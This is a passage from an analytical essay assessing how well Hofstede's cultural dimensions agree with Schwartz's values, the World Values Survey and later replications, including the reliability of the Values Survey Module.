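Only embeddedness passes the significance threshold of 0.37. So if people in a country emphasize obedience and family security in one survey, they usually do in the other, but a country's autonomy score in one survey is a poor predictor of its score in the other.

One likely reason is that Rokeach's list covers some types better than others. It has many values related to embeddedness, including family security, national security and being obedient, polite and self-controlled. It has little related to harmony beyond a world of beauty and a world at peace, and nothing about protecting the environment. The gap could easily explain the result for harmony, but poor coverage doesn't explain the result for autonomy, because the list includes being independent, imaginative, intellectual and broadminded, as well as pleasure and an exciting life.

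Vauclair and colleagues found that some of Rokeach's values that Schwartz had left out of his analysis formed a type of their own, which combined deep attachment to others with self-fulfillment. They called it Self-Fulfilled Connectedness and suggested that it may be an individualistic orientation similar to autonomy. If so, it could have weakened the match on autonomy. Rokeach's respondents rank values, so someone who puts love and friendship near the top has to move other values down, possibly including independence. People in an individualistic country could then get a low autonomy score because they expressed their individualism through different values.

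The new type is plausibly a form of individualism, but the evidence is indirect. The type correlates with happiness, non-material goals and economic development. Many things correlate with all three when rich and poor countries are compared, so these results don't show that it is individualism.

Differences between the samples may also have contributed. The Rokeach data came from many separate studies, and respondents in one country may have been older or less educated than those in another. Unmatched samples can distort countries' positions while leaving the structure of values intact. For example, if older people everywhere rank obedience, politeness and cleanliness higher, a country represented by older respondents would move along the embeddedness axis, but the three values would still go together. The positions on embeddedness may have held up because countries differ more on it than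 on the other value types.

### How closely Hofstede's scores match Schwartz's

Gouveia and Ros (2000), in *Hofstede and Schwartz's models for classifying individualism at the cultural level*, list the correlations that Schwartz found between his country scores and Hofstede's:

| Hofstede's dimension | Schwartz's type | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Autonomy | 0.54 | 0.81 |
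| Individualism | Embeddedness | −0.56 | −0.66 |
| Individualism | Egalitarianism | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Individualism | Hierarchy | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Power distance | Autonomy | −0.47 | −0.79 |
| Power distance | Embeddedness | 0.45 | 0.70 |

All of these are significant except the −0.22. The pattern for power distance is nearly the reverse of that for individualism, so Schwartz's data support a single contrast more clearly than two separate dimensions.

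Gouveia and Ros compared Hofstede's dimensions with Schwartz's across 20 countries, using Schwartz's teacher samples. Hofstede's individualism correlated with Schwartz's autonomy at 0.49, while power distance correlated with embeddedness at only 0.14.

The second result is largely due to Israel, which has the lowest power distance of the 20 countries (13) but the second-highest embeddedness. Without Israel, the correlation calculated from their table rises from 0.14 to 0.36, which is still not significant. The two surveys may have disagreed about Israel because they questioned different groups. According to a footnote, Israel's Schwartz score is the average of Christian and Muslim samples, whereas most of IBM's Israeli employees were presumably Jewish.

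Even the significant correlation of 0.49 leaves room for large differences in position. Their table ranks the 20 countries on both measures:

| Country | Rank on Hofstede's individualism | Rank on Schwartz's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 10 |
| Australia | 2 | 13 |
| Italy | 4 | 14 |
| France | 6 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 7 | 1 |
| Spain | 11 | 3 |

The United States ranks first on Hofstede's individualism but is only average on Schwartz's autonomy, perhaps partly because the two surveys measure different things. Hofstede's score comes from questions about work, such as whether a job leaves enough personal time, while Schwartz's covers curiosity, creativity and pleasure.

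Newer data show closer agreement. The supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism* report a correlation of 0.79 across 37 countries between Hofstede's individualism scores and Schwartz's contrast between autonomy and embeddedness. Hofstede's scores also correlate at 0.70 with indices based on the World Values Survey and at 0.71 with GLOBE's measure of collectivism. The newer measures correlate more strongly with one another, at 0.81 to 0.92. This is good evidence that all of them measure a common dimension and that Hofstede's scores, the oldest, measure it less precisely.

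Schwartz also revised his scores as new data came in. Finland's egalitarianism score, for example, fell from 5.26 in 1994 to 4.90 in 2011, according to Ng and Lim. That 0.36 drop is about as large as the standard deviation of the autonomy scores in the 20-country comparison (0.38), so the result of a comparison with Hofstede can depend on which version of Schwartz's scores researchers use.

### Cultural distance and trade

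Business researchers often combine a framework's dimensions into a single "cultural distance" between two countries. Ng, Lee and Soutar (2007), in *Are Hofstede's and Schwartz's value frameworks congruent?*, calculated such distances for 23 countries, once from Hofstede's four original dimensions and once from Schwartz's seven types. They used a formula by Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh:

$$D_{jk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(x_{ij}-x_{ik})^2}{V_i}$$

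Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of country *j* on dimension *i*, $V_i$ is the variance of that dimension across countries, and *n* is the number of dimensions. Ng and colleagues concluded that the two sets of distances were "not congruent".

This result is less damaging to the two frameworks than it sounds, because their distances can agree poorly even when their dimensions agree moderately. If two sets of normally distributed scores correlate at *r*, the squared differences between pairs of countries correlate at only *r*². For example, if each of four independent dimensions in one framework correlated at 0.5 with a counterpart in the other, the combined squared distances would correlate at just 0.25. Anyone who uses the distances themselves should still expect different results from the two frameworks.

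Ng and colleagues also related the distances to international trade. Countries traded less when they were culturally further apart, but the relation was significant only for Schwartz's values. Ng and Lim later repeated the test with more countries, entering each dimension separately. They used trade between four countries (Malaysia, Hong Kong, Mexico and Thailand) and 51 partners each, and controlled for geographic distance and differences in income. None of Hofstede's six dimensions predicted trade. Distance on Schwartz's egalitarianism and hierarchy did, but only in one direction of trade, where it raised the explained variance from 5% to 8%.

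That is weak evidence for preferring Schwartz's framework. Each of the 204 pairs includes one of the same four countries, so the pairs are not independent. The analysis also left out the size of the partners' economies, one of the strongest known influences on trade. In the same article, Hofstede's dimensions predicted consumer behavior, such as internet use, slightly better than Schwartz's did. A distance score could also place countries correctly without predicting trade.

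### Adding the Inglehart–Welzel map

Anneli Kaasa compared the frameworks of Hofstede, Schwartz and Inglehart in 2021 by their definitions. She took keywords from each researcher's descriptions of his dimensions, arranged similar keywords next to each other in a circle, and drew the dimensions as lines through it. Her main matches were:

| Hofstede | Closest counterpart in Schwartz | Related axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map |
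|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Intellectual autonomy versus the group-ties part of embeddedness | Traditional versus secular-rational |
| Power distance | Hierarchy versus egalitarianism | Traditional versus secular-rational |
| Masculinity | Mastery versus harmony | Survival versus self-expression |
| Uncertainty avoidance | The order-and-tradition part of embeddedness versus affective autonomy | Survival versus self-expression |

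This scheme helps clarify what the dimensions are supposed to mean, but it cannot show that countries get similar scores on them. Kaasa also had to adjust some dimensions to make them fit. She split embeddedness in two, left anxiety out of uncertainty avoidance and left gender equality out of masculinity. Both omissions follow later research, but they mean that the scheme matches revised concepts rather than the scores Hofstede published.

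Kaasa supports the scheme with earlier statistical comparisons, counting any correlation above 0.3 as a relation. This is a low threshold, since a correlation of 0.3 means only 9% shared variance. The follow-up *Elements of Schwartz's Model in the WVS* began to test the scheme with data, using ten World Values Survey items modeled on Schwartz's questionnaire.

Comparing dimensions one at a time can also understate agreement, because two maps can place every country at the same point but have different axes. If a map has two independent axes of equal variance, rotating them by 45 degrees makes each new axis correlate with each old one at only 0.71 in absolute value. Minkov and Kaasa (2024) argue that the best-known frameworks converge on one two-dimensional map, and that the Inglehart–Welzel map is a rotated and flipped version of it. Minkov is not a neutral judge, because their standard of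 comparison includes his own revision of Hofstede's dimensions.

They see Schwartz's framework as an exception because it has no dimension that separates East Asia from Latin America and Africa. If they are right, Schwartz's and Hofstede's frameworks agree mostly on the contrast between individualism and collectivism. Choosing different axes would not recover a difference between countries that is missing from Schwartz's scores.

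### How much of the agreement comes from national wealth?

In a chapter of *Comparing cultures*, Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) also found high correlations among Hofstede's individualism, Schwartz's autonomy and Inglehart's two dimensions. They argued that economic development moves societies toward individual freedom and away from traditional hierarchies. Wealth could therefore explain part of the agreement between these surveys, as it may for the 1984 matches.

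One way to check is to calculate the correlation between two measures *x* and *y* while holding wealth *w* constant:

$$r_{xy\cdot w} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xw}\,r_{yw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xw}^2)(1-r_{yw}^2)}}$$

Gouveia and Ros report the correlations needed for this. In their 20 countries, income per person correlates with individualism at 0.69 and with autonomy at 0.59. They also give corresponding figures for Schwartz's original comparisons, but the wealth correlation there is for autonomy and embeddedness combined, so the last two rows of the table are approximate.

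| Comparison of individualism and autonomy | Original correlation | With wealth held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Gouveia and Ros, 20 countries (teachers) | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Schwartz, teachers | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Schwartz, students | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Wealth accounts for most of the agreement in some comparisons and only a small part of it in others. Because there are so few countries, small changes in the original correlations greatly change the result.

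The results are also mixed when the 20 countries are split by wealth. Individualism and autonomy correlate at −0.33 among the nine richest in 1991 (Switzerland, Japan, Finland, Denmark, Germany, the United States, France, Italy and Australia) and at 0.62 among the other 11. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the two groups may not differ. Still, these data provide no evidence that differences between rich countries on one survey match those on the other.

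Wealth alone is unlikely to explain the strongest matches. If wealth were the only link between two measures, their correlation would equal the product of their separate correlations with wealth. Even the highest correlations with wealth that Gouveia and Ros report, 0.87 for individualism and 0.59 for autonomy, would produce only 0.51, well below the 0.79 found across 37 countries. Embeddedness correlates with wealth at −0.49 in the 20 countries, so wealth alone could produce a match of at most 0.49, even if the Rokeach scores tracked wealth perfectly. The actual match is 0.67. These calculations are only rough checks because they combine different sets of countries.

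Agreement that does come from wealth isn't necessarily spurious. If prosperity makes people more individualistic, two accurate surveys of individualism should both find more of it in rich countries. Schwartz (2006) argued in *A theory of cultural value orientations* that culture mediates the effects of social conditions on attitudes such as opposition to immigration. If so, holding wealth constant removes part of the cultural difference the surveys are meant to measure. But wealth could also affect the scores by changing how representative the respondents are. For example, teachers or IBM employees may differ more from the average citizen in a poor country than in a rich one. A correlation between two surveys cannot distinguish these explanations. Repeated surveys of the same countries provide better evidence, because they show whether values change as countries become richer.

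## Does Hofstede's questionnaire measure consistently?

The agreement between Hofstede's scores and other surveys supports the published country scores, many of which come from IBM employees. It doesn't automatically support the Values Survey Module (VSM), which researchers use to collect new data, because the module's questions have changed so much since 1980. When Gerlach and Eriksson tested three scales of the current version in 57 countries, answers to the questions within each scale were barely correlated, and the resulting scores hardly matched the published ones.

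### How the VSM moved away from the IBM questions

Hofstede's original scales were consistent by the usual standard. Gerlach and Eriksson give a country-level alpha of 0.84 for his three power distance questions and 0.77 for his six individualism questions, which correspond to average correlations between the questions of about 0.64 and 0.36.

These figures may overstate the questionnaire's consistency. Hofstede chose the questions from a much longer questionnaire after seeing which ones correlated across countries. Some questions correlate in a given set of countries partly by chance, and selecting them for that correlation inflates alpha. Only a new survey can show how much of the consistency was real.

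The later versions contain different questions. Hofstede issued an improved version in 1982, and M. H. Hoppe used it in a doctoral thesis to compare elites from 19 countries. The 1994 version drew on Hoppe's experience, added long-term orientation and set the number of questions at four per dimension. The 2008 version had seven dimensions, according to Geert Hofstede BV's *VSM 08* page, and Hofstede and his colleagues kept six of them.

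Hofstede never published alphas for the revised scales. He and Minkov write in the 2013 manual that they chose new questions for their similarity to items in other, reliable studies, but that "the reliability of the new dimension scores cannot be proven a priori". This is true of any new questionnaire, so someone has to test its reliability afterwards.

According to Hofstede's official *Values Survey Module* (VSM) page, the published scores rarely need to change. The Culture Factor updates its separate list more freely and replaced the individualism and long-term orientation scores in October 2023. Because the published scores have a history separate from the questionnaire's, the VSM's success or failure doesn't settle whether either list is accurate.

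### How alpha can be negative

The formula for Cronbach's alpha in terms of the average correlation is a special case of a more general one:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of questions, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of question *i* across country averages, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the countries' totals. If the questions are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If countries with high averages on one question tend to have high averages on the others, the totals spread out more and alpha is positive. If high averages on one question tend to go with low averages on the others, they partly cancel, so the totals spread out less and alpha is negative.

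Four standardized questions each have a variance of 1, and their total has a variance of $4 + 12\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between questions. An average correlation of −0.116 makes the total variance about 2.61, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/2.61), or about −0.71. Alpha can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so −0.71 looks extreme even though the average correlation is only slightly below zero.

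Alpha can be negative if people in some countries tend to rate almost everything about a job as very important. The power distance formula subtracts the average for question 02 (a respected boss) from the average for question 07 (being consulted). In those countries, both averages will be low, since 1 means "of utmost importance". Question 02 is reversed to calculate alpha, so this tendency then raises its average while lowering the average for question 07, and alpha falls. But the subtraction also removes the tendency from the country's score, so in this case a low alpha would make the scale look worse than it is. Researchers therefore also need to compare the scores with an independent measure.

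### The dispute over the 1994 version

Spector, Cooper and colleagues (2001), in *An international study of the psychometric properties of the Hofstede values survey*, tested the 1994 version in samples from 23 nations and provinces. At the country level, alpha was poor for every scale except long-term orientation, and some alphas were negative. With 23 countries, a scale with a true alpha of 0.70 could have an observed alpha as low as about 0.35 by chance, but it is unlikely to be negative.

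The results for individuals were no better, with marginal consistency for long-term orientation and individualism and inadequate consistency for the other three scales. Spector and colleagues also repeated Hofstede's factor analysis on country averages and did not recover his five dimensions. This result is weaker evidence than the alphas, because a factor analysis of 20 questions in 23 countries is unstable, for the same reasons as the analysis of Rokeach data from nine countries. Spector and colleagues concluded that the scales' validity was suspect and advised caution.

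Hofstede (2002) rejected this conclusion with three arguments in *The pitfalls of cross-national survey research*. Spector and Cooper (2002) answered them in *The Pitfalls of Poor Psychometric Properties*.

Hofstede argued that consistency among individuals is irrelevant for a questionnaire that compares countries. He was right in principle. A scale can be inconsistent at one level and consistent at the other, as the IBM answers about stress and plans to stay with the company show. But Spector and Cooper pointed out that they had reported alphas for both individuals and countries, and that the results differed little.

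He also argued that the samples differed in more than nationality, and that this poor matching had hidden the consistency between countries. Poor matching can lower alpha. For example, if one country's sample is mostly managers and another's is mostly clerks, the managers may report less fear of contradicting the boss without caring any less about being consulted, so occupation shifts the answers to one question and not the other. But poor matching can also raise alpha, if occupation shifts the answers to several questions in the same direction, so better matching would not necessarily have raised it. Gerlach and Eriksson report that when Spector and Cooper controlled for the samples' demographics in their follow-up, the scales performed no better.

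Hofstede did not always apply this standard strictly. In 2013, he accepted Fischer and Al-Issa's groups of Arab students as matched and large enough, although they had only 24 to 89 members. A power distance score from 24 respondents has a standard error of about 12 points, by the same calculation that gives 8.6 points for 50. Hofstede noted that the two researchers hadn't reported the numbers of men and women in each group, which could affect the masculinity scores, but he still used the scores to comment on how the Arab Spring had affected the seven societies.

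Hofstede's third argument was that the VSM must be reliable because there is so much evidence that its scores are valid. The logic is better than it may sound. A measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its own reliability:

$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{\text{reliability of } x}$$

A score that truly correlates at 0.80 with national wealth must have a reliability of at least 0.64, regardless of its alpha. But most of Hofstede's evidence consisted of correlations with the published IBM scores, which came from different questions than those in the 1994 version. This evidence shows that the IBM scores were reasonably reliable, but not that the 1994 version is.

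Spector and Cooper therefore have the stronger case on the VSM. But a low alpha doesn't mean that a score would change if researchers repeated the survey. Four questions about different aspects of a broad dimension could produce stable country scores without correlating much with one another. Studies that repeated early versions of the VSM found correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 between the measurements, according to a meta-analysis by Vas Taras and colleagues that Gerlach and Eriksson cite. If the scores from a new version also matched the published ones, the low alpha would matter much less.

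### Testing the 2013 version in 57 countries

Gerlach and Eriksson checked this possibility. Before presenting their results, they described four possible outcomes. One was Hofstede's, in which the scales are inconsistent but still reproduce the published country scores. They thought researchers could fix this problem by replacing the questions that didn't fit.

Their data came from an international study of how people react to norm violations, which included the VSM 2013 questions for individualism, power distance and indulgence. The study had 22,863 participants in 57 countries, about 400 per country on average. Local researchers recruited students in every country and other adults in 31 of them. Of the participants, 79% were students and 52% were women, and their mean age was 24.9.

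Gerlach and Eriksson addressed the argument about matching by repeating the analysis with a much more uniform group, the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. The table shows alpha for both groups and, in parentheses, the average correlation between questions that each alpha implies.

| Scale | Alpha, all participants | Alpha, young female students |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.13 (0.04) |
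| Power distance | −0.71 (−0.12) | −0.34 (−0.07) |
| Indulgence | 0.31 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.13) |

Matching the samples on age, sex and student status improved all three alphas, which gives Hofstede's argument some support. But the improvement is far smaller than the scales would need to reach an alpha of 0.70. The highest average correlation between a scale's items is 0.13, about a third of the 0.37 required.

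Chance is not a plausible explanation either. With 57 countries, a scale with a true alpha of 0.70 would rarely produce an observed alpha below 0.50. The country averages are also fairly precise. The standard error of the power distance index is about 3 points with 400 respondents, compared with 12 points with 24 respondents under the same assumptions.

The students may not be perfectly matched. University students are a more select group in some countries than in others, and they don't share an employer as the IBM staff did. But if the VSM needs samples as similar as IBM's, very few researchers can use it.

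### Do the new scores match the published ones?

Gerlach and Eriksson then correlated their country scores with the published scores, which they took from the consultancy's website in February 2020. They also correlated each question separately with the published scores. A positive correlation means that a question worked in the direction the formula assumes.

| Scale | All four questions (95% confidence interval) | Each question separately |
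|---|---|---|
| Individualism, 51 countries | 0.23 (−0.07 to 0.52) | Time for personal life −0.20; job security 0.20; interesting work 0.08; a job that family and friends respect 0.29 |
| Power distance, 51 countries | 0.17 (−0.10 to 0.39) | A respected boss −0.10; being consulted −0.11; fear of contradicting the boss 0.14; avoiding two bosses 0.54 |
| Indulgence, 48 countries | 0.28 (−0.01 to 0.51) | Time for fun 0.29; moderation 0.02; happiness 0.40; freedom from interference 0.10 |

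The new and published scores share only 3% to 8% of their variance. All three confidence intervals include zero, and none reaches the 0.60 that Gerlach and Eriksson consider adequate. This is strong evidence against Hofstede's claim that new VSM studies usually reproduce the differences between countries.

On each scale, the best single question matched the published scores more closely than all four together. The difference was clearest for power distance, where the question about two bosses correlated with the published scores at 0.54 and the full scale at only 0.17. The highest of four correlations will be somewhat inflated by chance, but 0.54 is too large to be explained by chance alone (95% confidence interval about 0.31 to 0.71).

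Gerlach and Eriksson attribute this pattern to the revisions. They think only one of the four questions, the one about two bosses, resembles an original power distance question. Similarly, the indulgence scores came from World Values Survey questions on happiness, freedom and leisure, and the VSM's happiness question is the closest to these. Answers about the importance of moderation, which should indicate restraint, were unrelated to the published indulgence scores. Countries with high scores may therefore be happier without valuing restraint any less.

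The revisions can't be the whole explanation. IBM employees also answered questions about fear of disagreeing with managers and about time for personal life, yet the corresponding VSM questions correlated at only 0.14 and −0.20 with the published scores. One possible reason is that the VSM question about fear also mentions students afraid to contradict their teachers, so many participants may have been thinking of classrooms rather than offices.

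### Are the students or the passage of time to blame?

The participants were young, mostly lived in cities and often had little work experience, but many VSM questions are about jobs and bosses. To check whether such samples can represent their countries, Gerlach and Eriksson compared their participants' autonomy values with those of nationally representative samples in the World Values Survey. The two sets of country averages correlated at 0.65 across 46 countries.

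This check is most convincing for individualism, because autonomy is a closely related value. The samples reproduced national differences in autonomy fairly well, yet their VSM scores for individualism bore little relation to the published ones. The check is less informative about power distance, because students who have never had a boss could value autonomy as much as other citizens do but see bosses differently. Gerlach and Eriksson's conclusion that unrepresentative samples cannot explain their results is therefore too strong for power distance.

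Cultural change could also have lowered the correlations with the published scores, because about 50 years separate the IBM survey from the new data, which were collected in 2019 and 2020. But it can't explain the low alphas, which depend only on how answers within the new survey relate to one another.

Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their scores with more recent ones, which Taras and colleagues had pooled from studies between 2000 and 2010. The correlation for individualism was 0.41 across 47 countries, higher than with the published scores but still inconclusive by their standard. For power distance it was 0.14 across 43 countries, no higher than with the published scores. Outdated scores may therefore explain some of the mismatch on individualism, but there is no sign that they explain the mismatch on power distance.

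Gerlach and Eriksson recommend other instruments for individualism and power distance, and the World Values Survey for indulgence. They also think the VSM has probably never been reliable. There is good evidence of this for the 1994 and 2013 versions, but less for the first version, which had more of the original questions. Their study does not cover the other three scales of the 2013 version, but they cite a separate test in which Minkov and Kaasa failed to reproduce masculinity and uncertainty avoidance across 47 countries.

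### Why small studies miss the problem

Most users of the VSM compare only a few countries, so they can't calculate a meaningful alpha. For *The Relationship Between Value Orientations and Personal Readiness for Activity in Youth* (2021), Perikova, Atamanova and colleagues gave the 2013 version to students in Russia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. They noted that three countries were too few for a reliability test, and followed the manual in assuming country-level reliability and treating valid scores as indirect proof of it.

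They correlated the scores of 601 individual students with other attitudes as evidence of validity. But the official conditions of use rule out comparing individuals, and correlations across individuals can't show that a scale works for countries. Some of the correlations are also unsurprising. For example, students with higher uncertainty avoidance scores were less happy (−0.28), but that scale includes questions about nervousness and poor health, which would be related to unhappiness whatever people thought about uncertainty.

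Perikova and colleagues also found that the Russian students scored significantly higher on individualism than the Kazakhstani students, by 53.6 to 49.7. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance in choosing the respondents, but it may not reflect a difference in individualism. That scale's alpha was close to zero in 57 countries, so the gap could come from one or two questions with little connection to the others.

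Translation adds another source of error. Geert Hofstede BV's *VSM 2013* page offers translations by other researchers in more than 20 languages and language variants, without quality control. If a translator makes one question sound stronger than the original, the average for the country where that translation is used shifts on that question alone. Researchers comparing three countries have no good way to tell this shift from a cultural difference.

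Hofstede's co-author Minkov (2017) wrote in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody had ever fully replicated it. He tested the model with older data and a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries, and proposed a new individualism index to replace Hofstede's.

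## Which of Hofstede's dimensions survive in later data?

Individualism has held up best in later surveys, although Hofstede's scores for some countries are probably wrong. Power distance largely duplicates individualism, long-term orientation has needed a new definition, and masculinity has very little support outside Hofstede's IBM data. Uncertainty avoidance is harder to judge because its scores are clearly related to something in later data, but perhaps not to what Hofstede meant to measure.

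### Pooling hundreds of small studies

The most favorable evidence comes from Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2012), *Improving national cultural indices using a longitudinal meta-analysis of Hofstede's dimensions*, which pooled 451 studies with over 2,000 samples and more than half a million people from 49 countries and regions. To allow for cultural change, they calculated separate country scores for different periods. The pooled scores resembled Hofstede's originals, but the resemblance weakened over time.

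Averaging 40 samples removes much of the error that comes from one unusual group of students or managers, but not errors that all the samples share, which could include publication bias. Hofstede's ranking is so well known that a result showing higher power distance in Sweden than in Malaysia would look like a mistake. If researchers or journals discard such results more often than results that match his ranking, the pooled scores will look too much like Hofstede's.

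The resemblance may have faded because cultures changed, or because Hofstede's questionnaire was revised and later studies no longer measured what the IBM survey had. Publication bias doesn't easily explain the fading, since it would make the resemblance look stronger.

### Three tests with national samples

The first large test is Minkov's survey in 56 countries, which the media agency MediaCom paid for. Minkov was Hofstede's co-author and had helped develop the model that his results undermined, but he also had an alternative model to promote, with only two dimensions. He shared the main findings with Hofstede several times before publication.

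Most of the IBM questions were about work, so Hofstede's dimensions might appear only in answers about work. Minkov and Kaasa (2021) checked this in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, using the International Social Survey Program's questions on work goals and work stress. Over 50,000 people in nationally representative samples from 47 countries had answered these questions.

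In *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018) used the largest data set. They combined the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, covering 495,011 respondents from 110 countries between 1981 and 2014. Among 237 questions about attitudes, they looked for those whose country averages correlated at 0.5 or more, in either direction, with one of Hofstede's dimensions. Twenty questions met this threshold for the four IBM dimensions, and ten of those had enough data to use. They added five questions that Hofstede and his colleagues had used for long-term orientation and indulgence.

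A factor analysis of these 15 questions across 63 countries produced three factors, which together explained 72% of the variance. Beugelsdijk and Welzel named them Collectivism–Individualism, Duty–Joy and Distrust–Trust. Because they had selected questions that correlated with Hofstede's scores, some agreement between his dimensions and theirs was guaranteed. Their results are more informative about which of his dimensions merge and which have no counterpart.

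### Individualism and power distance

All three tests support individualism. Minkov calls it robust, and his improved version replicated almost perfectly in the work data. Beugelsdijk and Welzel's five-question scale has an alpha of 0.87, while the individualism scale in Hofstede's current questionnaire had an alpha of 0.04 in Gerlach and Eriksson's data. Individualism is therefore much easier to measure than results from the current questionnaire suggest.

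Power distance does not form a separate dimension from individualism. The table shows how country averages on six of the questions correlate with Hofstede's scores for individualism and power distance. Each question is scored so that higher values go with individualism.

| World Values Survey question | Individualism | Power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Making one's parents proud is not a main goal in life | 0.65 | −0.60 |
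| Private ownership of business should increase | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | −0.52 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.63 | −0.47 |
| Employers should not put their own nationals first when jobs are scarce | 0.63 | −0.58 |
| Most people can be trusted | 0.51 | −0.54 |

None of the selected questions clearly tracks power distance without also tracking individualism, though at least some should if power distance were a separate dimension. Hofstede's own scores show the same overlap. In Beugelsdijk and Welzel's factor analysis of his six dimensions in 62 countries, power distance (0.85) and individualism (−0.87) loaded on the same factor.

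Hofstede kept individualism and power distance separate because he considered them conceptually distinct and because they were almost unrelated once he controlled for wealth. Beugelsdijk and Welzel doubt the conceptual distinction. They argue that people who think achievement should depend on merit will not regard the authority of a few over the many as natural. This is plausible, but a person could also value independence in private life and accept a strict boss at work. The data are more persuasive than this argument, and Minkov also concluded from his own survey that power distance is a facet of individualism–collectivism.

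The evidence for the individualism–collectivism dimension is much better than the evidence for Hofstede's country scores. His scores agree less closely with the newer measures than those measures agree with one another. In *Individualism–Collectivism*, one of the most recent studies, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues conclude that Hofstede's scores substantially overestimate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. They built a new index for 102 countries and territories from questions about freedom, tolerance and equality. Welzel and Minkov are co-authors, so the judgment is not independent, but the data come from large public surveys that other researchers can reanalyze.

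Errors of this kind can mislead anyone who uses the scores to explain other differences between countries. Obesity, for example, is common in the United States and rare in Japan. If the individualism scores place these two countries too far apart, obesity will look more closely related to individualism than it is.

The Culture Factor based its updated individualism scores on the 56-country survey that Minkov, Dutt and colleagues (2017) had used to build a new index in *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*. The Netherlands and Sweden now rank as the most individualistic countries, ahead of the United States. The consultancy suggests that the American drop may reflect rising inequality in the United States, and may also reflect a change in sampling, since IBM's American respondents were mostly white and the new sample followed the census. Neither reason would explain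 why Hofstede's scores seem too high for English-speaking countries in general.

### Uncertainty avoidance

Hofstede's theory of uncertainty avoidance predicts that in countries where people feel more threatened by the unknown, they also want more laws and regulations and more secure jobs. If this anxiety and support for rules don't go together across countries, one score can't represent both.

Minkov found that approval of restrictive rules and laws was associated with collectivism but not with national anxiety. Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores also did not predict the importance of job security, preference for a safe job, trust, xenophobia, well-being, innovation or economic freedom. In the work data, Minkov and Kaasa found no association between these scores and the questions that should measure uncertainty avoidance. They concluded that both uncertainty avoidance and masculinity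 are "misleading artifacts of Hofstede's IBM database".

A few years earlier, Minkov had helped produce the best evidence for the uncertainty avoidance dimension. Minkov and Hofstede (2014), in *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples*, used the 2010 European Social Survey, which covered 25 European countries and Israel. Their new measure was internally reliable and correlated at 0.81 with the original scores across the 17 countries that had both scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.93, so chance is a poor explanation for the correlation. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists the study as a successful replication.

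Both results could be correct. Anxiety and a preference for rules may go together within Europe but not elsewhere, for instance because northern European countries differ from southern and eastern ones in both respects. Uncertainty avoidance would then be a contrast within Europe rather than a general dimension of culture. The scores could still help a researcher compare Denmark with Greece, but they would be a poor guide to the difference between Denmark and Thailand.

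However, the scores are more than an artifact of IBM's data. In Beugelsdijk and Welzel's data, a country's uncertainty avoidance score correlated with low confidence in politics (0.56) and the justice system (0.61), and negatively with the share of people who thought that most others can be trusted (−0.53). These correlations cover 62 to 65 countries on several continents. With 64 independent countries, a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction would occur by chance about once in 40,000 tries. Even across the 948 correlations that Beugelsdijk and Welzel searched (237 questions times four dimensions), luck is very unlikely to explain all three.

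Minkov's finding on trust seems to contradict this, but he required predictions to withstand "various plausible controls", and the question about trusting people also correlates with individualism. Individualism is less able to explain the answers to the two questions about institutions, which had almost no loading on the individualism factor. IBM employees' answers around 1970 therefore seem to reflect a real difference between countries in how much people trust their institutions. That difference may not be uncertainty avoidance, since neither question asks about rules, stress or ambiguity, and people may distrust courts and politicians because these work badly in their country.

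### Masculinity

Masculinity did worse than any other dimension. According to Hofstede's theory, countries where people care more about pay and promotion should care less about cooperation and good relations at work. Minkov found instead that the two kinds of goals correlated positively across countries, and that neither was related to Hofstede's scores. The scores also did not predict competitiveness, compassion, religiousness, gender equality or foreign aid.

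In *What would people do with their money if they were rich?*, Minkov, Dutt and colleagues looked for Hofstede's masculinity dimension in a different kind of data, asking people in 52 countries what they would spend money on. The answers should reveal a preference for status or for helping others. Some of the supposedly masculine and feminine values appeared together, but on a different dimension that was unrelated to Hofstede's masculinity scores. The study shares MediaCom funding and several researchers with the 56-country survey, so it adds less independent support than its size suggests.

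Beugelsdijk and Welzel found only one question out of 237 that correlated strongly with masculinity (0.93). It asked whether a wife must always obey her husband. They excluded it because surveys had asked it in only 12 countries. Even with so few countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.98, so the correlation is hard to dismiss. But this is a single question about marriage, and Hofstede's theory predicts correlations with many other attitudes, which have not appeared in later surveys.

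In the factor analysis of Hofstede's scores, masculinity loaded 0.98 on a separate factor. Beugelsdijk and Welzel take this as a sign that the dimension is unique to Hofstede's framework. This result does not show that the dimension is real, because a column of random numbers would also be unrelated to the other five dimensions and form its own factor.

The Culture Factor has renamed masculinity "Motivation towards Achievement and Success" because some customers were uncomfortable with the old name. It has kept the scores and their interpretation, even though its new individualism scores come from the same survey that led Minkov to reject masculinity.

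### Long-term orientation and indulgence

Minkov proposes keeping long-term orientation in a revised form called flexibility–monumentalism. In monumentalist societies, people tend to think highly of themselves and to see themselves as the same person in every situation. In flexible societies, they tend to be more modest and to adapt to circumstances. East Asian countries are at the flexible end, and Latin American and African countries are at the monumentalist end.

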